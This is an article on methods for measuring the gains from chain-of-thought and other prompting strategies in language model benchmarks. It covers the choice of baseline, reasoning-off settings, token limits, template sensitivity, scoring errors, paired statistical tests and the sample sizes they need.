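Ariel and colleagues compared every pair of models to see which gained more from CoT, first against the requested baseline and then against the forced one. The answer changed for 21% of the pairs on MATH-500, 20% on GSM8K and 18% on BIG-Bench Hard. Changing the template alone reversed only 4% to 8%. Some of the reversals between baselines involve models with nearly equal gains, but on MATH-500, 314 pairs had gains more than 5 points apart under both baselines, and 50 of those still changed order.

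The gain from chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting can depend heavily on the baseline, even for a single model. On the 398 MATH-500 questions with numeric answers, Qwen4-Max scored 2.7 points higher with CoT than when asked for only the answer, and 16.0 points higher than when forced to give only the answer. When asked for only the answer, it still wrote long replies to 79% of the questions.

Ariel and colleagues propose a correction that estimates the smaller gain from the larger. Let C be a model's accuracy with CoT, F its accuracy with forced answers, and w the share of its requested answers that are long. If long answers are as accurate as CoT answers and short ones are as accurate as forced answers, then

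requested accuracy = w × C + (1 − w) × F

Subtracting this from C gives the gain over the requested baseline:

corrected gain = (1 − w) × (C − F)

For Qwen4-Max, that is 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points, close to the 2.7 observed. The table gives its results on a smaller set of 100 questions from each main benchmark.

| Benchmark | CoT (%) | Requested (%) | Forced (%) | w (%) | Gain over requested | Gain over forced | Corrected gain |
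|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.3 | 94.9 | 90.2 | 76 | 1.4 | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| MATH-500 | 98.9 | 95.5 | 83.9 | 76 | 3.3 | 15.0 | 3.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 92.0 | 84.0 | 75.9 | 39 | 8.0 | 16.2 | 9.9 |

The assumptions behind the formula hold only loosely. On MATH-500, long requested answers from the 29 models were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 46.9% for CoT and 17.7% for forced answers to the same questions, so they recovered much but not all of the gain from CoT. The formula also assumes that CoT helps equally on questions a model answers briefly and questions it answers at length, although those answered at length tend to be harder.

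On MATH-500, the correction removes most of the disagreement between forced and requested gains. The two put 84 of the 406 pairs of models in a different order, and the correction reduced that number to 24. On GSM8K the number fell from 83 to 48. On BIG-Bench Hard the correction helped only when the scoring program also accepted answers outside the required box.

The correction based on answer length didn't help at all on HotpotQA. Many correct answers there are long names, so an answer can pass 16 tokens without any reasoning, and only 20% of the long answers contained a reasoning step. Raising the cut-off to 64 tokens missed 87% of the answers that did contain reasoning. Chain-of-thought prompting also changed accuracy on HotpotQA by a median of only 0.7 points, so tiny differences between the baselines were enough to reorder the models. Many tasks outside mathematics also have wordy answers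 and small gains, so the correction is safest for questions with short numerical answers.

### How the same five examples can help or hurt

The baseline also matters for few-shot prompting. Ariel and colleagues put five GSM8K questions with bare answers before the test question. These examples lowered accuracy by an average of 5.67 points within the requested baseline but raised it by 2.87 points within the forced baseline.

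The difference arises largely because the examples suppressed spontaneous reasoning. In the requested baseline, the models wrote long replies to 43.7% of questions without examples, but to only 4.0% after seeing five examples that gave only the answer. The reasoning had been helping, and losing it hurt more than the examples helped. In the forced baseline, the models had no room to reason with or without examples, so only the benefit of the examples remained. The models whose share of long replies fell most also tended to be the ones whose gain changed sign, though the correlation was moderate (0.44) and its margin of error wide.

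The two ways of measuring put 181 of the 406 pairs of models (45%) in a different order, close to the 50% expected by chance. A claim that one model learns more from examples than another means little unless the baseline is given.

On BIG-Bench Hard, the same kind of prompt seemed to add 21.72 points to accuracy when the scoring program counted only answers in the required box. The gain shrank to 1.42 points when the program also accepted answers outside the box. Most of the original gain came from formatting, since the examples raised the share of replies with the answer in the box from 56.0% to 99.0%.

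### Which published findings survive a change of baseline?

The finding that CoT helps mainly with symbolic tasks holds up. On BIG-Bench Hard, Ariel and colleagues found that CoT's gain was 14.5 points larger on algorithmic tasks than on language tasks when they compared it with requested answers, and 18.2 points larger when they compared it with forced answers. If anything, the usual baseline of requested answers understates the difference between domains.

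Wei and colleagues and Kojima and colleagues claimed in 2022 that larger models gain more, but this claim is less secure. Ariel and colleagues tested it on eight series of models, each from one developer and differing only in size. On MATH-500, the gain rose with size in seven of the eight series when compared with requested answers, but in only four when compared with forced answers. The corresponding counts were six and eight on BIG-Bench Hard, and four and three on GSM8K. Eight series are too few to settle the matter, and four out of eight is the count expected by chance alone.

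They also compared each model's gain with its accuracy under the baseline. On MATH-500, a model whose forced accuracy was 10 points higher than another's typically gained 10.7 points more from CoT. With requested answers, the difference was only 0.3 points. A researcher would therefore conclude that strong models benefit much more than weak ones if the baseline used forced answers, but about equally if it used requested answers. Both measurements can be right, because strong models have often already reasoned in the requested baseline.

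### Is "reasoning off" really off?

Many newer studies use a model with its reasoning mode turned off as their baseline. This removes only the separate reasoning before the reply, so the model can still write out its reasoning in the reply itself.

Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, tested six models that have such a control: three sizes of Qwen3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. (Gemini's lowest setting is "minimal", which is not quite off.) They used two benchmarks with yes-or-no questions, two with multiple-choice questions, and two, GSM8K and MATH, where the model has to produce the answer without options. They measured three properties of each reply:

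- The Empty-Thinking Rate is the share of replies that contain nothing except the answer.
- Question–Pre-answer Relevance scores how closely the text before the answer relates to the question. A second model turns both into lists of numbers, and the score is the cosine similarity of the two lists, or 0 if there is no text before the answer.
- The Explicit Inference Rate is the share of replies in which another model finds at least one step of reasoning, such as a calculation or the elimination of an option.

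For the concert question above, "48 / 1.2 = 40" contains an inference, but the longer reply "Let me think about this. The answer is 40" does not. Five people read a sample of 600 replies and agreed, on average, with 98.8% of the model's judgements about which replies contained an inference.

The table gives the percentage of replies that contained explicit inference, across all six models. The strict prompt was "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning."

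| Setting | Yes or no | Multiple choice | Open-ended mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 5.2 | 45.6 | 99.7 |
| Reasoning off, strict prompt | 0.1 | 5.4 | 62.0 |

With the reasoning mode off and no further instruction, the models still wrote out reasoning on practically every open-ended mathematics problem. Studies that turn reasoning on and off on GSM8K are therefore mostly comparing long reasoning with short reasoning. This may be part of why Aggarwal and colleagues found that Qwen3's reasoning mode added so little on easy questions.

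On the open-ended problems, the strict prompt raised the share of answer-only replies from almost nothing to about 40%, and accuracy fell by about 15 points on average across the five models whose reasoning can be fully disabled. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions stayed near 85%. The 15-point drop roughly indicates how much the working in an "off" baseline can add to accuracy on mathematics. It is probably an underestimate, since most replies to the strict prompt still contained a step of working.

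Mathematics is harder than the yes-or-no questions in these benchmarks, so Lei and colleagues also checked whether the form of the answer matters by itself. They rewrote multiple-choice questions with numerical answers from MMLU and MMLU Pro in two other forms and gave them to Qwen3 32B with its reasoning mode off.

| Form of the same questions | Answer-only replies (%) | Replies with inference (%) | Accuracy (%) |
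|---|---|---|---|
| Is this proposed answer correct, yes or no? | 62.5 | 36.9 | 78.9 |
| Multiple choice | 10.5 | 87.0 | 77.8 |
| Open-ended | 0 | 90.1 | 52.6 |

The accuracies aren't comparable, because blind guessing scores 50% on a yes-or-no question and close to zero on an open one. But the other columns matter for any comparison across domains. The same settings can produce a baseline of mostly direct answers on one benchmark and a baseline full of reasoning on another, so CoT may appear to help less on the second only because the model was already reasoning. The baseline also varies by subject. On MMLU's four-option questions, all four models that Lei and colleagues compared gave the fewest answer-only replies in science and mathematics.

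With the reasoning mode off, adding "Think step by step" made most models write out their reasoning again. GPT-5.4 was the main exception and often still gave only an answer to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. If it does the same on the multiple-choice questions of Preet and colleagues, a CoT prompt may not recover much of the 12.74 points it gained there from its reasoning mode.

A model can also do hidden reasoning when the evaluator has requested none. The earlier GPT-5 model that Preet and colleagues left out of their on-off comparison did so on 18.2% of questions, using an average of 1,369 tokens on them. Switching to their medium setting raised its accuracy by 16.86 points, which would have been the largest gain in their study. The model probably reasoned because it has no real off setting. According to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a reference page for programmers, OpenAI's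 models before GPT-5.1 don't support the value "none" and reason at a medium level by default.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 used no reasoning tokens at the same setting, so they did no hidden reasoning. They could still have written out their working in the ordinary reply, for which Preet and colleagues allowed up to 4,096 tokens. If Claude Sonnet 4 did this often, its small gain of 2.10 points would understate how much reasoning helps it.

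### Which flagship models let users turn reasoning off?

Developers decide which settings each model accepts. Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking* lists these settings for each Claude model, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* does the same for the GPT-6 family. The table combines these lists with the models that Ariel, Lei, Preet and their colleagues tested.

| Model | Can a user switch reasoning off? |
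|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Only the reasoning before a reply, and not at the two highest effort levels |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Yes, except at the two highest effort levels |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Not fully; the lowest setting is "minimal" |
| Qwen4-Max | Yes |

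OpenAI's and Anthropic's most capable models always have reasoning available, while reasoning can be turned off completely in some of their smaller, cheaper models. A no-reasoning comparison therefore can't cover either developer's whole range, and limiting it to models where reasoning can be turned off leaves out the strongest.

Evaluators can't always use a forced baseline instead, because it requires them to write the start of the model's reply. Anthropic rejects requests that do this for Claude Fable 5.1 and doesn't let users turn that model's reasoning off, so evaluators can only ask for a short answer and then check whether the model reasoned first. Anthropic's responses show at most a summary of the reasoning, although users pay for all of the reasoning tokens.

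### How a forced answer can distort the result

Forcing an answer removes written reasoning, but it also puts the model in an unusual position. Some models answer differently because of it.

The clearest case in Ariel and colleagues' study is Qwen3.6 35B. When asked to answer MATH-500 questions directly, it wrote long replies to only 4% of them. Yet its accuracy rose from 36.2% to 50.7% when the researchers forced a direct answer by writing the start of its reply. They don't explain the difference, but it can't come from blocking reasoning, because the model was already answering directly. For this model, CoT looks about 14 points less useful against the forced baseline than against the requested one. Excluding the model changed the overall results little.

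Lei and colleagues saw the opposite effect. They gave four models the opening "The answer is", followed by the start of a box, and scored whatever the model put in that box. Compared with the same models with reasoning off, accuracy fell by 9 points on yes-or-no questions, 18 on multiple choice and 51 on open-ended mathematics. Much of the loss on mathematics presumably came from leaving out the working, since the models had reasoned on nearly all of those problems. That doesn't explain the loss on yes-or-no questions, where the strict prompt had already removed almost all visible reasoning without lowering accuracy.

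Most of that loss seems to come from formatting. In 6.9% of the yes-or-no replies, the prefilled box was empty, never closed, or held nothing the scoring program could read. If the models would otherwise have got those questions right as often as usual, these replies account for about 6 of the 9 points. Nearly all of the unusable boxes came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and they made up a third of its replies. Part of the remaining loss could arise because the researchers used a different version of DeepSeek for this test and fewer questions for two of the Qwen models.

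Lei and colleagues also didn't cut the replies short, so a model could reason inside the box before answering or correct itself afterwards. On open-ended mathematics, 17% of the replies contained a later answer that differed from the first. Ariel and colleagues prevented this with a 16-token limit, but they raised it to 64 tokens for the names in HotpotQA because a limit can cut off a long answer.

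### Choosing a baseline

For a deployment decision, the best baseline is the system as it would otherwise run, with the same settings and wording. This is usually a default baseline, or a requested one if the product asks for short answers. The wording matters because rephrasing the request for a final answer changed which model gained more in 13% of model pairs on GSM8K.

Ariel and colleagues estimated how much accuracy a team would lose by choosing the wrong baseline. Their hypothetical team can use CoT on only a third of its models and picks the ones that gain most. If the team asks its models for only the final answer but chooses them by their gains over forced answers, it loses 8.80 points of accuracy per chosen model on GSM8K and 13.08 on MATH-500, compared with choosing by gains over requested answers. The opposite mistake lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 3.0 points on the three main benchmarks.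 Multiplying each gain over forced answers by 1 − w cut the team's shortfall against the best possible choice from 13.2 to 0.8 points on MATH-500. Measuring w takes only about 50 questions and no answer key.

These losses depend on the team having to ration CoT. When the researchers instead gave it to every model whose gain exceeded a fixed number of points, the two baselines led to different decisions for only 3% to 16% of models, because most models gained so much that they passed the threshold with either baseline. A team deciding only whether to use CoT with one model on mathematics will usually reach the same decision with either baseline.

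A team that doesn't yet know how it will run its models can split a trial between the two baselines. In a simulation with 100 questions, Ariel and colleagues scored each trial by the larger of its losses under the two baselines. On GSM8K, the split trial lost an average of 1.83 points, compared with 2.78 for the better of the two single-baseline trials.

A test of the most a model can do should instead compare the strategy with the strongest set-up already available, such as one with reasoning mode on, a generous length limit and clear instructions about the answer format. A strategy that beats only a weakened version of the model hasn't raised that maximum. For example, Ge and colleagues found large gains from worked examples on AIME, but with their direct prompt, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model had solved three of 30 problems.

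To isolate the effect of written reasoning, an evaluator needs a baseline with as little of it as possible. On yes-or-no questions, a strict request for only the answer is enough, and forcing an answer by starting the model's reply adds only a risk of distortion. On open-ended mathematics, a request doesn't reliably stop the reasoning, so it is better to force the answer and count the unusable replies. It also helps to compare forced answers with the short requested answers to the same questions. If their accuracy differs much, as it did for Qwen3.6 35B, starting the reply has changed more than the model's room to reason.

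## How should a comparison be run and analysed?

Even with the right baseline, an apparent gain can come from a length limit, a faulty scoring program or a lucky choice of wording. The steps below are in the order an evaluator would take them, and each guards against a particular error.

### Write down the question first

The evaluator should start by writing one sentence that names the strategy, the baseline, the model, the tasks and the measure of success, such as "Does adding 'Let's think step by step' to our current prompt raise this model's accuracy on insurance questions?" Otherwise it is easy to choose the question after seeing the results. A study with four strategies, six datasets and two measures has 48 results to choose from. Even if no strategy had any effect, two or three of them would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

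How similar the prompts must be also depends on the question. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, recommends identical scoring in every comparison. It also recommends holding prompts and settings constant to test whether a prompt suits a model, but notes that finding the most a model can do may require a different prompt for each model.

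### Use the same questions in every condition, and enough of them

In a paired comparison, the same model answers the same questions under both conditions. A hard question is then hard in both, and only the questions whose outcomes differ between the two affect the result.

Comparing averages taken over different sets of models can mislead, as the results of Preet and colleagues show. They ran the direct prompt on all their model configurations, including 15 commercial reasoning configurations on which they tried no other technique, and it averaged 60.79%. They ran CoT prompting on only 12 configurations, where its average works out at 58.7%, so CoT appears to lower the score by 2 points. On the same 12 configurations, the direct prompt averaged 55.8%, so CoT raised the score by 2.9 points. Preet and colleagues base their conclusions only on such matched comparisons.

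The evaluator should also work out beforehand how many questions the test needs. Let d be the share of questions on which the strategy changes whether the answer is correct, in either direction, and let g be the net gain. A formula that Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, applies to benchmarks then simplifies, for small gains, to

number of questions ≈ 7.85 × d / g²

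The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gain of size g if it exists. If a strategy corrects 6% of answers and changes another 4% from right to wrong, then d is 0.10, g is 0.02, and the test needs 7.85 × 0.10 / 0.0004, or about 1,960 questions.

| Answers that change | To detect 1 point | To detect 2 points | To detect 5 points |
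|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7,850 | 1,960 | 310 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 3,920 | 630 |
| 30% | 23,500 | 5,890 | 940 |

Many benchmarks have too few questions to reliably detect the gains reported on them. If 10% of answers change, the smallest gain that can be reliably detected is about 2.4 points on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, 4 points on MATH-500, and just over 6 points on a set of 200 questions. Kotawala checked 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard and found that 11 had too few questions to reliably detect a gap of the size displayed. Those 11 included all seven comparisons with a gap of 2 points or less and none of the 23 with a gap above 5 points.

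Some sample-size calculators assume that each condition gets different questions, and adjusting their output for pairing in the obvious way can leave a test with about half the questions it needs. In Kotawala's worked example, three of five common tools and formulas led to 515 questions when the test needed 1,028.

The other mistake is to treat related questions as independent. Kotawala examined two models whose scores on MMLU Pro differed by 6.6 points, mostly because of a few subjects. If the questions were independent, 432 would have been enough to detect the gap. After accounting for the grouping of questions into 14 subjects, the number rose to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains. This correction matters when a claim applies beyond the subjects in the test. It is likely to matter for CoT, because its gains on mixed benchmarks come largely from questions with calculations.

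### Record the settings and leave them alone

The evaluator should record the exact model version, system prompt, temperature, reasoning setting and token limit, and keep them the same in every condition unless the test is about one of them. The exact version matters because a developer can change a model without changing its name. A system prompt that asks for brief replies could suppress the reasoning that a CoT prompt asks for. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely one.

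The token limit can do the most damage, because it cuts off long replies and leaves short ones alone. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3 8B on GSM8K with the same prompts and scoring and changed only this limit:

| Token limit | Replies cut off (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.0 | 0.08 |
| 256 | 59.2 | 51.55 |
| 512 | 3.0 | 92.04 |
| 1,024 | 0.2 | 93.18 |

A study with a limit of 256 tokens would have underestimated the model's step-by-step accuracy by more than 40 points while barely affecting its accuracy with a direct prompt. The same limit did even more harm with the reasoning mode on, because the model spent all 256 tokens on reasoning, never reached its answer, and scored 8.4%. Verma recommends raising the limit on a separate set of questions until almost no replies reach it, and then reporting the share that still do.

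The program that runs the model can also affect the results. Verma cites a 2026 study by Pape and colleagues in which one model's accuracy on GSM8K varied by 16.6 points across five programs. In Verma's own tests, changing how a single program computed attention altered the text of 39% to 55% of replies, so a temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee identical output. An evaluator should run all conditions on the same software and hardware. Running each question several times helps average out randomness, but the repeats don't count as extra questions.

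### Try several templates

Small changes to a template can change scores a lot, even when the meaning stays the same. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), the test templates differ only in details such as "Answers" or "ANSWERS", one colon or two, and "A." or "A)". Sclar and colleagues found differences of up to 76 points between formats with the same meaning, according to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026). That is an extreme case, but large differences are common enough to matter. The same paper cites Cao and colleagues, who found a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, slightly wider than the gap for the 7-billion-parameter version.

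Newer models are still sensitive to how a prompt is arranged. Verma gave Qwen3 8B the same five solved examples in five different orders and tested it on 1,000 MMLU questions. Accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that adding more examples or using a larger model doesn't remove the sensitivity to format that Sclar and colleagues found.

*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) explains that Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting how results vary across plausible formats. Mizrahi and colleagues similarly called for multi-prompt evaluation in 2024. To test a prompt strategy, the evaluator should draw perhaps five to ten templates at random, use each in every condition, and report the average gain and its range.

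Using the same templates for the strategy and the baseline matters as much as using several templates. If the choice of template typically moves accuracy by 5 points either way, giving the strategy and the baseline different templates will typically put the measured difference between them off by about 7 points (5 × √2). With a shared template, much of this error cancels. Ariel and colleagues, who shared templates in this way, found that at least 95% of the variation in CoT gains between models reflected stable differences, and the rest came from the templates.

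### Tune on separate questions, with equal effort

Most people try a few versions of a prompt before settling on one. If they choose using the test questions, the winning score is partly luck. Suppose ten prompts are equally good, and for any two of them, one is right and the other wrong on 10% of 200 test questions. The best of the ten will score about 2.4 points above their average by chance. Comparing it with an equally good baseline that had only one version would therefore show a gain of about 2.4 points on average, even though neither prompt is better.

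The evaluator should tune on one set of questions and test on another, as Krazius and colleagues did. The baseline should get as many attempts and tuning questions as the strategy. The International Network also asks evaluators to document each prompt revision, the reason for it and its effect on the results, so that readers can see how much tuning the evaluators did.

Unequal prompts have affected prominent comparisons. When Google announced its Gemini models in December 2023, it listed a score of 90.0% on MMLU for Gemini Ultra and 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. For Gemini, Google had sampled 32 CoT answers to each question and taken the most common one if enough of them agreed. The GPT-4 score came from an ordinary prompt with five solved examples. Google's technical report also gave results with matching prompts:

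| Prompt on MMLU | Gemini Ultra (%) | GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples | 83.7 | 86.4 |
| 32 sampled CoT answers | 90.0 | 87.3 |

GPT-4 was 2.7 points ahead with one prompt and 2.7 points behind with the other. The announced 3.6-point lead reflected differences in both the models and the prompts.

### Score every condition with one checked rule

An extraction rule can favour one condition even when every condition uses it. Verma scored the same GSM8K replies with three rules. Taking the last number in the reply gave an accuracy of 90.37%. Taking only the number after a required marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule, which looked for phrases such as "answer is" or for an equals sign near the end, gave 54.59% because it often picked up an intermediate result.

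Preet and colleagues came across a similar problem. Their prompts asked for the answer as a small data object, and the program read the last such object in the reply. Self-Analogical prompting, the best technique on models without reasoning, has the model make up and solve practice problems first, so its replies contain several answers in the same format. Reading the first object instead of the last lowered that technique's score by more than 30 points and changed every other technique's by 0.2 points or less.

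The rule for extracting answers can also fail more often when a prompting strategy changes the style of the replies. On AG News, Dwivedi and Soni's first program couldn't read 19.5% of Llama 3.3 70B's replies when the prompt had no examples and 76% when it had five. The model's score (macro-F1) fell by 0.540, from 0.796 to 0.256. With a corrected program that could read nearly all of the same replies, the score fell by 0.122, from 0.907 to 0.785, so more than three-quarters of the apparent harm from examples came from scoring errors.

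Dwivedi and Soni attribute the error to long replies that name the category at the end of a sentence, but this explanation doesn't fit their own materials well. Their first program, as printed, looks for a category name anywhere in the reply, so it should have found the one in their sample sentence. That sentence is also longer than the 20 tokens they allowed. The cause of the error is therefore unclear, although its size is clear.

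Unreadable replies can create false gains as well as false losses. In *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), a study of compressed prompts and replies, a Claude Sonnet model seemed to gain 5 points on CommonsenseQA from compression, but the program had read only 3.7% of the uncompressed replies. The study leaves out gains from compression where the program read fewer than 95% of the uncompressed replies, which is a sensible rule for any comparison. Failure rates also depend on the dataset, which matters when comparing domains. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a pattern-matching program failed on 0.1% of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's replies on one set of science questions and on 25.2% of its replies on GPQA.

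Some evaluators compare the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A to D as its next token, instead of reading its replies. Verma found that this works only if the prompt leads the model to give a letter at that point. A Qwen3 model scored 77.2% on MMLU questions when it wrote its answers, but 21.1%, below chance, when the evaluator compared letter probabilities after a chat-style prompt. For Mistral 7B, the gap between the two methods was only 1.6 points.

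To check a scoring rule, the evaluator can read a random sample of replies from every condition, including some that the rule marked wrong. In *LogicSkills* (2026), a model checked 100 extracted answers against the full replies and flagged five. A person then reviewed those five and ten others and found one clear error and one ambiguous case. Ariel and colleagues used both a strict and a more lenient rule, and human raters agreed with 98.1% of the answers that only the lenient rule accepted. Reporting both scores shows how much of a gain comes from format.

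When a model grades the outputs, the wording of its prompt is another setting to test. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), rephrasing the grader's prompt changed the ranking of models in 43.3% of prompt comparisons on a question-answering task, but never on a set of open-ended conversations.

### Test the difference question by question

In the study by Krazius and colleagues, retrieved examples had the best average score, 78.33%, followed by fixed examples at 77.83%. Each average covers 1,200 answers, so the difference is six correct answers. Whether that difference is meaningful depends on how many answers changed in total between the two methods.

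The exact McNemar test, which Krazius and colleagues used for individual datasets, compares the split among these changed answers with tosses of a fair coin. If b is the number of questions that only the first prompt got right, and c the number that only the second got right, the p-value is

p = 2 × [the sum of C(b + c, i) for i from 0 to the smaller of b and c] / 2^(b + c)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. The table applies this to three ways in which a six-question lead could arise.

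| Only the first prompt right | Only the second prompt right | Exact McNemar p |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 13 | 7 | 0.26 |
| 36 | 30 | 0.54 |

A test that ignored the pairing would give p = 0.77 in all three cases, because it uses only the two totals. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), which compares three prompts for sorting scanned documents, describes such a test as invalid for paired data and less powerful.

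The McNemar test needs answers that are either right or wrong. For answers scored on a scale, or for gains averaged over several templates, the evaluator can use a paired bootstrap, which Sprague and colleagues used to test their smaller gains. Each random draw should sample whole questions, keeping all the answers to a question together, so that 200 questions in five templates count as 200 questions, not 1,000.

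The bootstrap can mislead when few answers change. In *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026), one bootstrap interval lay entirely above zero although the exact McNemar test gave p = 0.0625. That p-value arises when only five answers change, all in the same direction. A random resample of the questions then cannot show a loss, and it shows zero gain only if it misses all five, which happens less than 1% of the time. The interval therefore excludes zero, even though five tosses of a fair coin would all land the same way one time in 16. Comparisons with few changed answers are common. In the email experiments in *Lost in the Request* (2026), fewer than ten answers changed in 20 of 114 comparisons.

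Testing several strategies calls for a correction for multiple comparisons, such as the Bonferroni correction that Sprague and colleagues applied. The Holm method, which Krazius and colleagues used, gives the same protection against false positives and misses fewer real effects. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests, the second with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. For p-values of 0.005, 0.015, 0.02 and 0.04, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/4 = 0.0125 for every test, so only the first passes. Holm's thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so all four pass.

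Kotawala calculates that a Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons roughly doubles the number of questions needed. It is often better to name one main comparison in advance and treat the others as exploratory.

### Compare strategies at the same cost

Sprague and colleagues object that CoT uses more computation. To address this, an evaluator can spend as much money on the baseline as on CoT, for example by sampling several direct answers at a temperature above 0 and taking the most common one.

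The number of direct answers an evaluator can buy for the price of one chain-of-thought (CoT) reply depends on token prices. Suppose a question has 150 tokens, a direct answer has 5, a CoT reply has 300, and an output token costs five times as much as an input token. A direct answer then costs as much as 150 + 25 = 175 input tokens, and a CoT reply costs as much as 150 + 1,500 = 1,650, so one CoT reply costs about as much as nine direct answers.

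How much voting helps depends on how the errors are spread across questions. If a model gets every yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, the majority of nine answers will be right 73% of the time. But suppose it is right 80% of the time on half of the questions and 40% of the time on the other half. Its accuracy is still 60%, but voting raises it only to 62%, because the majority is usually wrong on the harder half. If CoT scored 64%, it would gain 4 points over one direct answer but less than 2 over the majority of nine.

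The evaluator should report the average numbers of input, output and reasoning tokens next to each accuracy. For example, the higher reasoning limit that Preet and colleagues tested raised accuracy by at most 2.10 points and used 342 to 788 more reasoning tokens per question, so each additional correct answer took at least 16,000 extra reasoning tokens.

Results for each task belong in the report too, because an average depends on the mix of tasks. A strategy that gains 12 points on calculations and loses 1 point on everything else gains 5.5 points overall on a benchmark where half the questions are calculations. The same strategy loses about a third of a point in a product where calculations make up 5% of the questions.

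### A small design for two domains

Suppose a company wants to know whether asking its model to reason step by step helps it check invoice totals, and whether any gain carries over to sorting customer complaints. The company could test this as follows.

1. Collect 600 questions with known answers in each domain, and 100 more in each for tuning.
2. Choose three conditions: the current prompt, the same prompt with a request to reason step by step, and several sampled answers to the current prompt at the same cost as the second condition.
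3. Name the main comparison, which is the second condition against the first.
4. Write five templates, and use all five in every condition and both domains.
5. On the tuning questions, spend equal effort on each condition. Check how many replies hit the token limit, how many the scoring program can't read, and how often the model reasons under the current prompt.
6. Freeze the prompts and settings, run the test questions once, and read a random sample of replies from each condition to check the scoring.
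7. Calculate the gain in each domain, and then the difference between the two gains.

Testing few-shot prompting would need one more step, since each domain requires its own solved examples.

The last calculation is the one that tests transfer. The table shows invented results, for a single template to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Invoices | Complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that reasoning corrected | 120 | 42 |
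| Answers that reasoning spoiled | 48 | 30 |
| Gain (points) | 12.0 | 2.0 |
| Standard error (points) | 2.1 | 1.4 |

The standard error measures how much a gain would typically vary from one random set of questions to another. It is √((d − g²) / n), where n is the number of questions, so for invoices it is √((0.28 − 0.0144) / 600) = 0.021, or 2.1 points. The two domains have separate questions, so the standard error of the difference between their gains is √(2.1² + 1.4²), about 2.5 points. The strategy helps more with invoices, by 10 points, with a 95% interval of 10 ± 1.96 × 2.5, or roughly 5 to 15. With all five templates, the company would get the interval from a bootstrap that draws questions separately in each domain.

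To show that a gain differs between tasks, a comparison has to test the difference between the gains, as well as each gain separately. If reasoning had corrected 54 invoice answers and spoiled 30, the gain would be 4 points, with a p-value of about 0.01. The complaints gain of 2 points has a p-value of about 0.2. The data would fit equal gains on both tasks just as well as a strategy that works on invoices and doesn't transfer, because the gains differ by only 2 points and the interval for that difference runs from about −2 to 6.

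Such an interval doesn't show that the gains are equal either. In a similar analysis of prompts and decoding methods, *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) treats any interval that includes zero and extends beyond 3 points as inconclusive. The company should likewise decide beforehand how large a difference it is willing to ignore.

Detecting a difference between gains takes more data than detecting a gain. Each domain needs about 7.85 × (d₁ + d₂) / D² questions, where d₁ and d₂ are the shares of answers that change in the two domains and D is the difference to detect. If 20% of answers change in one domain and 10% in the other, 600 questions per domain are enough to detect a difference of about 6 points. Detecting 2 points would take nearly 5,900 questions per domain. For tests with many domains, the US standards agency NIST recommends a generalized linear mixed model, a kind of regression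 that estimates each question's difficulty along with each model's accuracy. NIST finds that this method measures uncertainty more efficiently than simpler ones.

Finally, the company should report the accuracies as well as the gains. A strategy that halves the number of errors raises accuracy by 20 points in a domain where it starts at 60%, but by only 10 points where it starts at 80%.
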